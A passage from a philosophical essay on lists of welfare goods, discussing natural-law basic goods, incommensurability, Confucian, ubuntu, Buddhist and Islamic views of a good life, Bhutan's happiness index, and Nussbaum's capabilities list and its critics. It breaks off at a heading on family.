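The wide definition also worries some Christians. Peter Leithart, in an essay for the Theopolis Institute, asks whether religion as such can be a basic good if the more-than-human source turns out to be an idol. First Things' *Reply to Leithart* answers that the good consists in asking the basic questions of human existence, answering them as well as one can, seeking harmony with the divine and living with integrity. It adds that people can pursue any basic good in immoral ways. The blog The Underground Thomist argues that perverted religions are not good, and that the law should leave people free to practise them only because without that freedom nobody could discover their errors. So two philosophers can both list religion as a basic good and still disagree about whether a particular religion benefits the people who practise it.

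### Marriage and family

Natural-law lists already included friendship and having children when Finnis added marriage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry asks whether marriage is more than a combination of these goods. If it is not, listing it separately would count them twice, so marriage should be listed separately only if it provides some further good that nothing else does.

For Finnis, the further good is a union of husband and wife that is both a friendship and a bodily union of the kind that can produce children. Same-sex couples cannot have this good on his definition. The political theorist Stephen Macedo objected in 1995 that sterile couples cannot have children either, yet Finnis thinks they can have the good. The reply is that a sterile couple's sexual acts are still of the reproductive kind. Few people will find this convincing unless they already accept much of Finnis's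 sexual ethics. According to David, Finnis holds that natural reason can support the moral teaching on marriage without revelation. Even if he is right, someone who rejects the teaching has no reason to accept a list that builds it into one of its items.

A broader definition of marriage would avoid the controversy, but it would also make marriage harder to tell apart from a very close friendship, because Finnis uses the disputed feature to make marriage a distinct good. Gómez-Lobo's "family" is a better candidate for the list, partly because it also covers parents, siblings and grandparents. The woman with the job offer is worried about her ageing parents, and adding marriage to the list would not cover that concern.

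### Whether one basic good can be better than another

Grisez and colleagues deny that any basic good is better than another. They argue that we could measure friendship against knowledge only if the two were the same kind of thing or if both reduced to something more basic that served as the measure. In the first case they would not be two categories of good, and in the second they would not be basic. They make a similar claim about particular options. A person may want a beach holiday and a mountain holiday for exactly the same reasons, but each has some appeal that the other lacks.

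Shea, following the philosopher Ruth Chang, distinguishes incommensurable goods, which have no common unit of measurement, from incomparable goods, which cannot be ranked. Someone can be sure that making up with an old friend is better for her than reading the newspaper without being able to measure how much better. Grisez and colleagues argue reasonably against a common unit, but their argument does not show that the goods are incomparable. Koons, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, agrees that there is no common unit but rejects the stronger claim that the goods cannot be ranked.

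Even a complete ranking would leave some choices open when there is risk. Suppose the woman ranks a successful move abroad first, staying second and a failed move last, and thinks the move has a 60% chance of success. If success is worth 10 and failure 0, moving has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. She should move if staying is worth 5 and stay if it is worth 8, although her ranking is the same in both cases. Without units, she cannot do this calculation, and nobody can add the goods up into an index of welfare.

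Philosophers who think that the basic goods are incomparable still accept grounds for choosing between them. Koons lists four: a person may feel more drawn to one option; an earlier commitment may favour it; the other option may break a moral norm; or one good may depend on another, as hearing any more music depends on staying alive. Finnis adds that each basic good can reasonably seem the most important to a person who focuses on it. A scholar who puts truth first does so because of her own temperament, upbringing, capacities and opportunities, not because truth outranks the other goods. If this is right, people in one society can give family more weight than achievement, and people in another can do the reverse, without either group being mistaken about welfare.

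Shea thinks some rankings are mistaken. He argues that a person with a life-threatening illness should go to hospital rather than out to dinner with a friend, and that it is better to know whether God exists than to know how many alien species there are in *Star Wars*. He also thinks a workaholic who barely sees his wife and children has a flawed plan of life. Shea then discusses a man who has promised to help a friend move house and learns on the way that his son is badly hurt. The man should go to his son, and Shea thinks the relative importance of the goods at stake is sometimes essential to explaining such judgments.

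The hospital example is weak because there will be no more dinners with friends if the patient dies, and Finnis's side can accept that as a reason. They can also say that the workaholic and the father have duties to their children. Grisez and colleagues think morality sets some priorities; for a child, obeying a parent's legitimate commands comes before any other interest. Shea replies that this changes the subject from what is good for people to what is right, and that a simpler explanation is that family matters more to people's flourishing than the competing interests. He also points out that parents sensibly rank the needs of infants, who have no plans or commitments of their own. Together with the *Star Wars* example, this makes complete incomparability hard to believe. Shea claims only that people can compare basic goods in some cases, other things being equal.

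Shea thinks that religion, at least in the form of a major world religion, usually adds more to a life than work and play do. But he concedes that arguments from intuition have little force for readers who do not share the intuition, and few atheists will share this one. Oderberg goes further and ranks religion above every other good. He would rather die without friends than without having performed certain basic acts of worship. He would also paint a church rather than a barn, unless his family were starving and only the barn paid enough to feed them. Murphy lists religion too but sees no good reason to put it first. Grisez and colleagues think that only a religious commitment can unify a good person's life, because harmony with God is at stake in every choice between right and wrong. They still deny that religion is a better good than the others.

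The woman's choice may depend less on this dispute than one would expect. If there is a church near the new job, even Oderberg could tell her to go, since she can worship God there as well as where she lives now. She would still be leaving her congregation, which most of these philosophers would count as a loss of friendship.

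## Confucian, African, Buddhist and other accounts of a good life

Natural-law philosophers include religion among the goods that make a life go well, but otherwise their view of welfare is much like that of secular philosophers. Both think a life goes well to the extent that the individual living it has enough of the right goods. Some psychologists and philosophers think this view is a product of Western individualism. If they are right, adding religion and family to the list of goods may not be enough.

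### The charge of individualism

The psychologist John Christopher argued in *Situating Psychological Well-Being* (1999) that every theory of well-being depends on a moral vision, a view of what a person is and should become. He thought the main Western theories depend on an individualist one. Psychologists who forget this will mistake their theories for universal truths about healthy minds, and they may then judge non-Western people, ethnic minorities and women less healthy because they live by a different ideal.

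A well-known set of scales shows how this could happen. Ryff (1989), in *Happiness Is Everything, or Is It?*, divided psychological well-being into self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's environment, purpose in life and personal growth. *Social Media Mindsets and Well-Being in Emerging Adults* used a short version of the scales, with eighteen statements that people rate from 1 to 6. One of the autonomy statements is "My decisions are not usually influenced by what everyone else is doing". Suppose two women give the same ratings except on the three autonomy statements. The first rates each of them 5, and the second, who makes every big decision with her family, rates each of them 2. If a researcher adds up the ratings, the second woman scores nine points lower, though her life may be going just as well.

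Ryff's scales include one for positive relations with others, but the autonomy scale is a problem because it treats holding out against other people as a strength. The self-acceptance scale may raise a similar problem. Joshanloo, Van de Vliert and Jose (2021), in *Four Fundamental Distinctions in Conceptions of Wellbeing Across Cultures*, cite a study in which negative self-descriptions went with depression in the United States but not in Japan. In another study, Americans who failed at a task persisted less at the next one, whereas Japanese participants who failed persisted more than those who had succeeded. So self-criticism might be a warning sign in the United States and an ordinary way of improving oneself in Japan. This is decent evidence against reading the scores in the same way everywhere, but it does not show that self-acceptance is worthless to Japanese people, and Joshanloo and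 colleagues allow that self-criticism may make people in Asian countries feel worse.

Other critics extend the charge to positive psychology, the study of happiness and personal strengths. *Dreaming The American Dream* (2008) objects that the movement endorses self-fulfilment as the ultimate goal in life, and Cabanas (2018) connects its individualism with neoliberal ideology. Even if Cabanas is right about that connection, the individualism could be politically convenient and still be correct.

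The charge applies less clearly to philosophers' lists. Nicolson (2014), in *Living well by ubuntu*, reports a lecture in which the philosopher Thaddeus Metz said that characteristic Western ideas of the good life make no essential reference to other people. That is a fair description of hedonism, but Hurka, Fletcher, Rice and Hooker all list friendship or love, which require other people. Hooker's version of autonomy is also compatible with staying at home for one's parents' sake.

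A better version of the charge concerns how philosophers use their lists. They treat a relationship as one item that a person has, next to her knowledge and her pleasures. Hooker's comparison of two lives works only if that item can vary while the rest stay fixed. But someone may think that being a daughter is part of who the woman with the job offer is, and so deny that we can take away the relationship and leave the same person with the same other goods.

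The critics could be claiming that the list omits a good, that it misdescribes a good it already contains, or that welfare belongs to a family or community as well as to an individual. They often make these claims together, although each needs a quite different argument.

### Family roles and ritual

Kim (2020), in *Confucianism and the Philosophy of Well-Being*, builds an account of welfare from early Chinese texts. According to a 2024 summary of the book, Kim holds that the virtues are parts of a flourishing life and not only means to one. Families matter partly because people learn virtue in them. But Kim also argues that family life is good in itself:

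1. A person's roles make up who she is, and family roles are important ones.
2. Filling such a role well is good in itself.
3. So filling a family role well is good in itself.

In the *Mencius*, a Confucian classic of about the fourth century BCE, someone asks what the emperor Shun would do if his father killed a man. Mencius answers that Shun would let the judge make the arrest, then give up the empire like a worn-out shoe, carry his father off to the coast and live there happily, with no thought of the throne. On Hurka's scale, which ranks plans higher if they affect many people for a long time, this would presumably be a huge loss of achievement, but Mencius seems to think that Shun would hardly notice it.

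One objection to the argument is that a man from a family of smugglers may also owe his identity to his role in it, but it is hard to believe that excelling as a smuggler's son is good for him in itself. Kim can answer that virtue limits which ways of filling a role count as filling it well. This seems right, but virtue then explains much of what roles were supposed to explain.

In the *Analects*, the sayings of Confucius, he tells one questioner never to disobey his parents, and elsewhere says that a son may gently object but must then follow their lead. Yang (2019), in *Filial Piety and Ritual*, takes these demands literally but thinks the child is the one who benefits. In Yang's account, what the parents command matters less than the practice of obeying them and observing the rituals. This practice builds habits that let the child respond well to complicated situations, just as years of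 practising scales let a jazz musician improvise.

On this account, obedience is an instrumental good, and a risky one, because a child who practises under a cruel parent may mostly learn fear. Yang admits that people have abused filial piety, especially in authoritarian settings, and says that children can later adopt better models, such as the sages. If a good teacher could provide the same training, this argument, unlike Kim's, gives us no reason to put family on a list of welfare goods.

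So Kim claims that the short secular lists omit a good, filling family roles. He also counts virtue as part of welfare, unlike Hooker, who tentatively left it out. In their introduction to sixteen papers on well-being in different traditions, Flanagan, Letourneau and Zhao (2019) report that every tradition studied treats being moral, by its own standards, as necessary for a life well lived. However, "a life well lived" may mean an admirable life rather than one that is good for the person, so this does not settle the dispute with Hooker.

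In both Kim's argument and Yang's, the benefit goes to the son or daughter, so neither argument requires the family to have a welfare of its own.

### Communion with other people

*Ubuntu* means humanness in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and people often explain it with the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Hoffmann and Metz (2017), in *What Can the Capabilities Approach Learn from an Ubuntu Ethic?*, interpret this as a kind of perfectionism in which personhood comes in degrees and people develop it by prizing communal relationships. Someone who fails badly at this may be called "not a person" in everyday speech, but she keeps her human rights.

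*Relational Normative Economics* (Metz, 2020) divides communion into two parts. People *identify* with each other when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or shame in what the group does, and cooperate on terms that everybody knows. They show *solidarity* when they sympathise with each other and help for the other person's sake. Either can exist without the other. Members of a football crowd may identify with each other but do nothing for a man who has lost his wallet, while an anonymous donor may help people with whom she shares no way of life. If the woman with the job offer moves abroad and sends money home, she may show her parents more solidarity than before, but she will share less of their life.

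The ubuntu account adds fairly little as a claim about a missing good. Hoffmann and Metz themselves say that the attitudes involved in communion are more or less what English speakers call friendliness, or love in a broad sense. Communion covers neighbours and colleagues as well as close friends, but a philosopher could fairly easily extend "friendship or love" to include them.

It is more interesting as a claim that philosophers misdescribe the goods they list. At an ubuntu gathering in 2007, Metz met an elderly woman who said her problem with being poor was that she had no money to give away. A list theorist would probably count money as an instrumental good because of what she could buy with it, but she minded poverty because it stopped her from caring for people. Hoffmann and Metz make a similar point about capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something one has reason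 to value. They argue that someone who gains a capability by depriving others has not fully attained it. On their view, relating well to other people is part of what the other goods are.

This is attractive in some cases and strained in others. A scientist who makes a discovery by stealing her assistant's notes does seem to have achieved less. But a man who learns Greek from a stolen book still knows Greek. Metz's remarks on mental health are also doubtful. In the lecture that Nicolson reports, Metz says individualism cannot explain why autism or ADHD is bad, and ubuntu can, because such conditions inhibit loving relationships. But many autistic people have close friendships, and some of their difficulties come from how others treat them. Metz does not claim that ubuntu is a complete account of a good life, and he would combine it with Western ideas.

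Metz distinguishes three kinds of theory about what gives a being moral status. Individualists base it on something within the individual, such as the capacity for pleasure. Corporatists hold that the group is what ultimately matters. Relationalists, including Metz, base it on an individual's capacity to relate to others. These theories are about who deserves moral treatment, but the distinction is also useful for welfare, because someone can believe that relationships make up much of a good life and that the life still belongs to an individual. Hoffmann and Metz explicitly reject giving primacy to the group.

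Other African philosophers seem to go further. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, quoted by Metz in *Developing African Political Philosophy*, wrote that "the good is identical with the welfare of the society". But this may mean only that good actions are those that help the society's members. It is a claim about who or what has welfare only if it means that a society can be better or worse off in ways that its members' gains and losses don't account for.

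### Freedom from craving

The Buddha taught that suffering arises from craving and ends when craving ends. Desire theorists of welfare also care about frustrated desires, but they would normally want to satisfy them. Suppose one person has ten desires and satisfies eight, while another has two and satisfies both. A desire theorist who counts satisfied desires prefers the first life. Someone who counts frustrated desires prefers the second because it has none. This is closer to the Buddhist view, although a Buddhist would add that even satisfied cravings tend to return.

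Owen Flanagan, in *The Bodhisattva's Brain* (2011), describes what remains of Buddhist flourishing if one gives up karma and rebirth. A person flourishes by being wise and virtuous. She understands that everything is impermanent and that she has no permanent self, and she is compassionate. A calm happiness usually comes with this. Joshanloo and colleagues write that Buddhism dismisses any kind of hedonism. Buddhism does reject chasing pleasure, but their claim can mislead because Buddhists care a great deal about suffering and early texts praise the joy of meditation.

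Equanimity is plausibly missing from the usual lists of goods, though Grisez and colleagues include something like it, inner peace. But the main Buddhist complaint is that the lists misdescribe pleasure, achievement and friendship, because people normally pursue them with craving. On this view, it is good to love someone and want them to flourish, but clinging to them causes suffering. A Buddhist friend might therefore care less about whether the woman takes the job than about whether she is going for status or staying out of fear.

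The Buddhist view of the self complicates the question of who bears welfare. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, compared a person to a queue or an army, which is nothing more than its members. He concluded that suffering has no owner, and that we should relieve it because it is suffering, whoever seems to have it. If he is right, welfare ultimately belongs to neither individuals nor communities. Most Buddhist philosophers still accept that persons exist in an everyday sense, as queues do. A Buddhist can therefore list what makes a person's life go better, but the list would be a useful way of talking rather than the deepest truth about what matters.

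### God, the afterlife and the earth

In *A Comparison of Western and Islamic Conceptions of Happiness* (2013), Mohsen Joshanloo describes an Islamic view that people find happiness by submitting to God, and that happiness in this world matters less than in the next. On this view, hardship can be good for people if it brings them closer to God. The eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali gave a perfectionist argument for a similar view in *The Alchemy of Happiness*. He argued that each human faculty delights in what it was made for, as the eye delights in beautiful things. He thought the heart was made to know the truth, and since nothing is greater than God, no knowledge brings more delight than knowledge of God.

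The claim that closeness to God is a missing good resembles the natural-law case for religion, and a list of goods could include it on condition that God exists. The afterlife is harder to accommodate, because it changes how long a life lasts. Suppose a career adds ten units of welfare a year for thirty years, for a total of 300. An afterlife that was better by only one unit a year would outweigh the career after three centuries and then continue forever, so believers can hardly give it an ordinary weight on the list. However, Muslims do not usually conclude that earthly goods are worthless, and the Qur'an tells people to seek the next world without forgetting their share of this one.

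The Islamic account also describes autonomy differently. Ryff counts yielding to outside pressure against a person. Al-Ghazali holds that a person who submits to God frees himself from the rule of his appetites. But welfare still belongs to the individual. According to the Qur'an, no soul carries another's burden, so each person faces judgment alone. Psychologists who class Muslim countries as collectivist could easily miss this.

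Metz explains that the Andean idea of *buen vivir*, or *sumak kawsay* in Quechua, involves harmony with nature as well as with other people, and that its aim is to live well but not necessarily better than others. Harmony with nature hardly appears on the other lists. Chappell's natural-law list includes the natural world, but for many Andean people the earth is more than an object of appreciation. Flanagan and colleagues describe traditions in which people live well only if they are on good terms with "invisible neighbors", who may be gods, ancestors, animals or the earth itself. A Bolivian law calls Mother Earth a sacred, living being. If the earth is alive in the relevant sense, it may have a welfare of its own, and philosophers have been wrong to restrict friendship to human beings.

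### What a longer list can fix

If a list omits a good, its author can add it. Someone convinced by Kim can add "filling family roles" below "knowledge" on the list, as long as the new item does not count the same benefit twice.

Adding an item to a list of goods does not help if the list misdescribes a good already on it. Suppose a list gives a businesswoman four units for an achievement gained by cheating her sister. If we add "communion" to the list, she may score zero for it, but she keeps her four units. Hoffmann and Metz would presumably say that the achievement itself is worth less than four. Accommodating them would mean rewriting the entry for achievement, and perhaps most of the other entries, so that the value of each depends on how the person treats others.

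A list of goods for individuals also can't capture the welfare of a group, if groups have any. We can test whether someone believes they do by adapting Hooker's comparison of two lives. Suppose four siblings would each be exactly as well off living in four different countries as in one village, even counting their feelings for each other. Anyone who thinks the family would still be worse off if they scattered believes the family has a welfare of its own. Most people would probably insist that one of the siblings must be missing something, which suggests they are thinking about the welfare of the individuals.

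The belief is more tempting when a group outlasts its members. If the last speakers of a language live comfortably and have no regrets, it can still seem that something has gone badly for their people. A simpler explanation may be that the world has lost something valuable without anyone being worse off, as when a great painting burns. To show that groups have welfare, an argument has to rule out this explanation, and none of the arguments above does.

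### Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index

Bhutan, a small and mostly Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas, has an official list of its own. Ura, Alkire, Zangmo and Wangdi describe it in *A Short Guide to Gross National Happiness Index* (2012). The government's researchers interview people about nine domains, each of which has one-ninth of the total weight:

- psychological well-being
- health
- time use
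- education
- cultural diversity and resilience
- good governance
- community vitality
- ecological diversity and resilience
- living standards

The domains contain 33 indicators with unequal weights. Spirituality is one of four indicators of psychological well-being and has a third of that domain's one-ninth share, or about 3.7% of the whole index, the same as household income. Respondents report how spiritual they consider themselves and how often they pray, meditate and think about karma. Family and community relationships each have a fifth of the weight of community vitality, or about 2.2% of the index. Together they count for less than sleep, which has half of the time-use domain, or about 5.6%.

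Each indicator has a threshold for having enough, and exceeding it doesn't raise the score. The index counts people as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of the weighted indicators. In 2010, 41% of people met this standard. The other 59% fell short, on average, in 43% of the weighted indicators, which gave the country a score of 1 − (0.59 × 0.43), or about 0.74.

The index includes goods that the short secular lists leave out, but it differs from them less than its reputation suggests. Someone with no spirituality can count as happy if she does well in other areas. Al-Ghazali would object to counting worship as part of psychological well-being, alongside life satisfaction and pleasant emotions. The researchers build the whole index, even "community vitality", from individuals' answers, so a community has no score apart from its members.

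### Who speaks for a tradition

Bhutan's list also illustrates a political danger. One of its culture indicators covers *driglam namzha*, a traditional code of dress and conduct, and has the same weight as family. In 1989 the government began to enforce the code across the country, including in the south, where many people were Nepali speakers, most of them Hindu. To many of them, the code belonged to another culture. Protests followed, and in the early 1990s around 100,000 Nepali speakers fled or were forced out.

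Similar worries apply within families. Later Confucian morality told a woman to obey her father, then her husband and finally her son. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that a group's more powerful members, who are mostly men, usually define its values. Confucian and African philosophers can reply that these abuses are not essential to their theories, and many have tried to remove them. Hoffmann and Metz note that African theorists now advocate less gendered and less paternalistic ways of reaching agreement. The philosopher Uma Narayan adds, in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), that women who criticise their traditions belong to those traditions too, so it is a mistake to treat their complaints as Western imports.

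Thinkers within these traditions also disagree, even about fundamentals. Mencius thought human nature contains the beginnings of virtue, while Xunzi, another early Confucian, thought people need guidance from outside. Chinese thought also includes Daoists, who doubt that there is any determinate best way to live. Hoffmann and Metz acknowledge that some African philosophers value communal relationships only as a means to well-being or vitality. In *Reframing Development*, Ogonegbu and Ogelenya (2025) hope that African communitarian ethics can correct the individualism of the capabilities approach, but *Replacing Development* finds most criticisms of development made in the name of African values weak.

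Disagreement within a tradition is no reason to ignore it. Western philosophers disagree about welfare too, and nobody concludes that there are no Western theories of it. Hoffmann and Metz say that they are developing a theory, not reporting what most people in any society believe, and they leave out the ancestors so that it will appeal more widely. This is a good reply, but if the ubuntu account does not report what most southern Africans think, it cannot be used to show that a Western list misrepresents them. Its defenders have to persuade people by argument, as Hooker does for his list.

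A different problem with evidence about what people think is that researchers often treat nations as cultures. Biswas-Diener (2022), in *Wellbeing research needs more cultural approaches*, sees some truth in this but warns of its limits. In one study, Hispanic Americans reported more frequent and more intense positive emotions than Asian Americans, a difference that a national average would hide. Flanagan and colleagues mention people who leave Chinese villages for Shenzhen, adopt much of the modern city's idea of a good life and still feel they have lost something. A single migrant can hold both views, so it is not obvious which culture she should represent.

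The sixteen papers that Flanagan and colleagues introduce all conclude that some welfare goods are internal to particular traditions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the editors had asked for papers on conceptions of well-being that challenge the search for universal ones. It would be more informative to ask people open questions before deciding what to measure. Biswas-Diener and a colleague did this in India before surveying poor people in Kolkata, and added questions about privacy and crowding as a result. Among people who lived on pavements and railway platforms, those who shared their living space with more people were more satisfied with their lives. Biswas-Diener suggests that living with friends and family may protect people from the worst effects of poverty. If so, their company was at least an instrumental good, but the survey could not show whether it was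 also good in itself.

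## Lists agreed for public purposes

Governments have to decide what to protect in their constitutions and what to count as poverty, even while philosophers disagree about whether worship is good for people. Bad decisions can lead to policies like Bhutan's dress code. Some philosophers and economists therefore want a public list that people can accept without sharing a full theory of the good life. They defend such a list by arguing that a wide range of people could endorse it, or that a fair procedure produced it.

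### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach in the 1980s. Functionings are the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve functionings that the person has reason to value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates the difference with two equally malnourished people, one who is fasting but could choose to eat and one who has no food.

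Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten capabilities, which she thinks governments should guarantee to everyone up to some minimum level. In shortened form, her 2011 version is:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health, including food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from violence, and choice about sex and having children.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: education, the arts, pleasure, and freedom of speech and worship.
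5. Emotions: loving people, grieving for them, and growing up without crippling fear.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and planning by it, with liberty of conscience.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and caring about them, and having their respect as an equal.
8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play.
10. Control over one's environment: political participation, property and decent work.

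Religion appears under the fourth, sixth and seventh headings, always as a freedom or as a ground on which nobody may discriminate. The full text does not contain the words "family" or "community", and family life falls mostly under emotions, affiliation and choice about having children.

If both countries protect worship and association, the woman with the job offer has the capabilities on this list whether she goes or stays. Nussbaum intends the list to leave that choice open. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes it as a minimum threshold of justice, which need not specify how anyone should live.

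### Agreement for different reasons

Nussbaum first defended the list with an Aristotelian argument about what makes a life truly human. In the mid-1990s she changed the defence but kept the list almost as it was. She now appeals to an overlapping consensus, John Rawls's term for agreement on principles among people who support them for different reasons. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced worship is worthless to God, and an atheist might support it because he wants the state to leave him alone.

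People would no longer agree on the list if it contained functionings. Atheists would reject a list that required everyone to worship, and monks would reject one that required everyone to eat well. A list of opportunities lets the monk fast, and Nussbaum thinks that respecting his choice is part of respecting his dignity. *Logos, Pathos and Ethos in Martha C. Nussbaum's Capabilities Approach* (Gasper, 2014) points out that people can even use their freedom to choose a life with very little choice, such as life in a religious order. Nussbaum also keeps the headings vague so that each society can interpret them in its own way. Germany and the United States, for example, can define freedom of speech differently because of their different histories.

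Some believers may still not want the opportunities. Nussbaum argues that celibates have reason to want the sexual opportunities they turn down, because abstinence is meaningful only if they could do otherwise. Gasper replies that many hermits may disagree. For example, a monk who prays for an end to temptation would presumably be glad to lose the opportunity.

Congregations raise a more serious problem, because one person's opportunity to worship with others depends on what the others do. Suppose that forty of a congregation's fifty members take jobs abroad. Each has used a freedom on Nussbaum's list, and nobody has restricted the remaining ten members' right to worship, but those ten may lose the congregation. Sen holds that goods such as religious institutions and minority languages matter only because people value them on reflection, so an institution has no right to survive once people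 stop valuing it. That seems right if the forty had lost interest in the congregation, but it does not help much if they miss it as badly as the ten do.

### Who decides which objections count

Nussbaum revised her list after discussions with academics and women's groups, notably in India. She believes that it "already represents what it proposes: a type of overlapping consensus" (quoted in Gough, *Lists and thresholds*). Susan Moller Okin found it suspicious that so many conversations had changed the list so little. The development economist Frances Stewart thought the list reflected the values of a typical American liberal.

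The philosopher Alison Jaggar, in *Reasoning about Well-Being* (2006), and the economist S. Charusheela, in *Social Analysis and the Capabilities Approach* (2009), criticize Nussbaum for deciding herself which objections count. In a discussion group, one woman might want the right to own land, while another might say that wives should leave property to their husbands. Nussbaum could treat the first view as an informed wish and the second as an adaptive preference, meaning one formed by adjusting to unjust circumstances. She might be right about both women, but if she sorts all the replies this way, the consensus will consist of people who already agree with her.

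Nussbaum had answered a similar complaint from Okin in 2004 by separating the justification of her list from its implementation. She argues that her list is the best one but says citizens must debate it and decide whether to adopt it, and she calls it "open-ended and humble". This should reassure anyone who fears that she wants to impose the list, but it does not answer Jaggar's objection, which is about the justification. Anyone who consults people does have to discount some replies, or a single bigot could veto the right to equal respect. But it would help if Nussbaum said in advance what kind of objection would make her remove an item.

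A stricter test can also limit the author's discretion. Len Doyal and Gough ask what anyone needs to take part in their own society without serious harm, and they answer physical health and autonomy. They then work out what these require, such as food, housing and close relationships. Gasper considers this more rigorous than Nussbaum's question about what makes a human life decent. The disadvantage is that the list includes friendship only because people need it to function, while most people value their friends for other reasons.

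### Procedures for making a list

Sen has never published a fixed list, and he does not think philosophers should. In a passage quoted in *Choosing Dimensions* (Alkire 2008), he says he has nothing against listing capabilities but opposes "a grand mausoleum to one fixed and final list". He thinks a fixed list would pre-empt public debate and stop people from learning that something else matters. He also thinks the right list depends on its purpose. A study of extreme poverty might need only nutrition, shelter, health and a few other items, while a study of a rich country would need more. People do not have to agree on exact weights, since rough agreement is enough for some comparisons.

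Alkire sympathises but complains that this leaves researchers without much guidance. Public discussion can also go badly wrong, as Stewart has argued. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns therefore proposed five criteria for anyone who draws up a list:

1. State every item openly so that others can dispute it.
2. Explain and defend the method that produced the list.
3. Make the items as abstract or as concrete as the purpose requires.
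4. Write an ideal list first, and only then cut it to fit the available data and money.
5. Include everything important, and no item that reduces to another.

The fourth criterion is especially useful. Researchers often leave out friendship or religion because they have no figures for it, but a reader who sees only the final list might think they judged it unimportant. With two lists, the reader can see what was left out. The fifth criterion is much harder to apply because it does not settle which things are important.

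Alkire finds that researchers choose their items in five ways, usually without saying so:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use whatever data exist | income and schooling in Brazil | ignores what people value |
| Make assumptions | Nussbaum's list, at least in part | the assumptions may be wrong, and nobody may get to challenge them |
| Borrow a list with public backing | human rights | may hide conflict and leave out the poor |
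| Hold continuing discussions | village planning in Pakistan | local elites can take over, and results from different places are hard to compare |
| Study people's values and behaviour | international surveys | people cannot object to the researcher's conclusions |

Alkire prefers discussion where feasible, though most projects will need to combine methods. The Pakistani organisation SUNGI spends six to twelve months forming committees in a village before the villagers agree on a development plan. If men and women meet separately, each group chooses its own priorities, and the two groups then negotiate. This partly protects against the danger Okin described, that powerful men will speak for everyone.

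Discussions also need a starting point, and Alkire uses Finnis's basic goods, including religion, as prompts. She lets each group decide what they mean and how much they matter. When she used this approach in Pakistan, she found that even very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material things. The prompt may have encouraged some of them to mention religion, but leaving it out would have discouraged them from doing so. Alkire's method at least lets a group say that a prompt is unimportant.

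### What the published lists have in common

In *Dimensions of Human Development*, Alkire (2002) compared lists from poverty studies, cross-cultural psychology, moral philosophy, quality-of-life research, participatory development and work on basic needs. Her 2008 chapter sets out 37 such lists side by side. About three-quarters of them include health, food or physical survival, and nearly two-thirds include love, friendship or some other close relationship.

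The goods that critics find missing from philosophers' lists are much rarer. Seven of the 37 lists mention family or marriage by name, six mention community, and six mention religion, faith or salvation. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also includes religion, but as a freedom, and the psychologist Erich Fromm's need for "a frame of orientation and devotion" might count as well. Two of the six lists that mention religion describe what tends to accompany happiness, so their authors need not think religion is good in itself.

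These figures exaggerate the neglect. "Affiliation" can include family, and a disaster relief handbook has no reason to list salvation. Still, only two of the lists name all three goods, and both come from research into how people see their own lives. One is from a 1976 study of Americans, and the other is from *Voices of the Poor*, a World Bank study of poor people's views in many countries. The poor people's list includes being able to bring up one's children and see them married, good relations in the family and community, and religious observance. Americans named the same three goods, which suggests that the gap may lie between experts and everyone else as much as between the West and other places.

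### Asking people about Nussbaum's list

Wolff and de Shalit, in *Disadvantage* (2007), counted thirty-nine lists in Alkire's survey and started from Nussbaum's instead of writing a new one. They worried that philosophers' intuitions may be unrepresentative, so they held 98 long interviews in England and Israel with people who provided welfare services and disadvantaged people who used them.

The interviewers first asked, without prompts, which functionings were most important. People mentioned health, a home, paid work, education and a sense of belonging. Surprisingly many forgot to mention food, and Wolff and de Shalit reasonably conclude that they took it for granted. An open question can therefore miss a good because the people interviewed already have it.

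Next, the interviewers showed people a card with fourteen items and asked for comments. Ten were Nussbaum's, and Wolff and de Shalit had added three: doing good to others, being able to live within the law, and understanding the law. The remaining item was a decoy, "complete independence", meaning never having to rely on anyone's help. Anyone who approved of it as readily as the rest was probably not paying attention. Finally, the interviewers asked what was missing from the card, and Wolff and de Shalit added speaking the local language.

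Most of Nussbaum's items won broad support, but some people wondered how practical reason could be so important when so few manage it. One interviewee wanted to remove freedom of religion from the list. A man who had been homeless said that food, shelter and health were worthless without a sense of belonging, although others had found community oppressive. The most interesting addition is doing good to others. Wolff and de Shalit think Nussbaum's list makes people look too much like recipients, and one interviewee told them that being human means wanting to give as well as receive. Thaddeus Metz heard something similar from the elderly woman who minded poverty because she had nothing to give away.

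Wolff and de Shalit did not choose their interviewees at random, and they claim no statistical significance. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews saw no sign that they had steered the answers, but thought they could have explained the selection more precisely. They also showed everyone Nussbaum's categories, and approving an item on a card is easier than thinking of a missing one. The interviews are good evidence that her list makes sense to people in two rich countries and that even there it needed additions, but they cannot show that people elsewhere would accept it.

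### The price of agreement

Leaving a good off a public list can do harm. In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006), Wolff describes how British governments in the 1960s and 1970s moved people from slums into tower blocks. The new homes had better heating, kitchens and sanitation, but the move broke up communities and left people lonely and often in worse health. In *On Fertile Functionings*, de-Shalit and Wolff (2013) suggest that having supportive friends helps people to secure other functionings. If so, even a planner who cared only about health should have taken residents' ties to their neighbours into account.

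Worship is harder to add to a common list, since many believers would be offended by the suggestion that its point is better health. If the list describes worship as good for everyone, atheists will reject it. If it mentions only the freedom to worship, nearly everyone can accept it, but it doesn't distinguish someone who has built her life around God from someone who has never thought about God. For a constitution this is probably the right choice, because a state that ranks ways of life is likely to put the majority's first. But the woman with the job offer is already free to go or stay, and she wants to know which would be better for her.

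## What people in different countries say they value

Critics who complain that Western lists neglect family, religion and community usually assume that people elsewhere value these things more. Survey evidence so far largely supports that assumption for religion but mostly contradicts it for family. The evidence on community is thin, but people in the rich countries of East Asia mention friends and community less often than Westerners do.

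### Family

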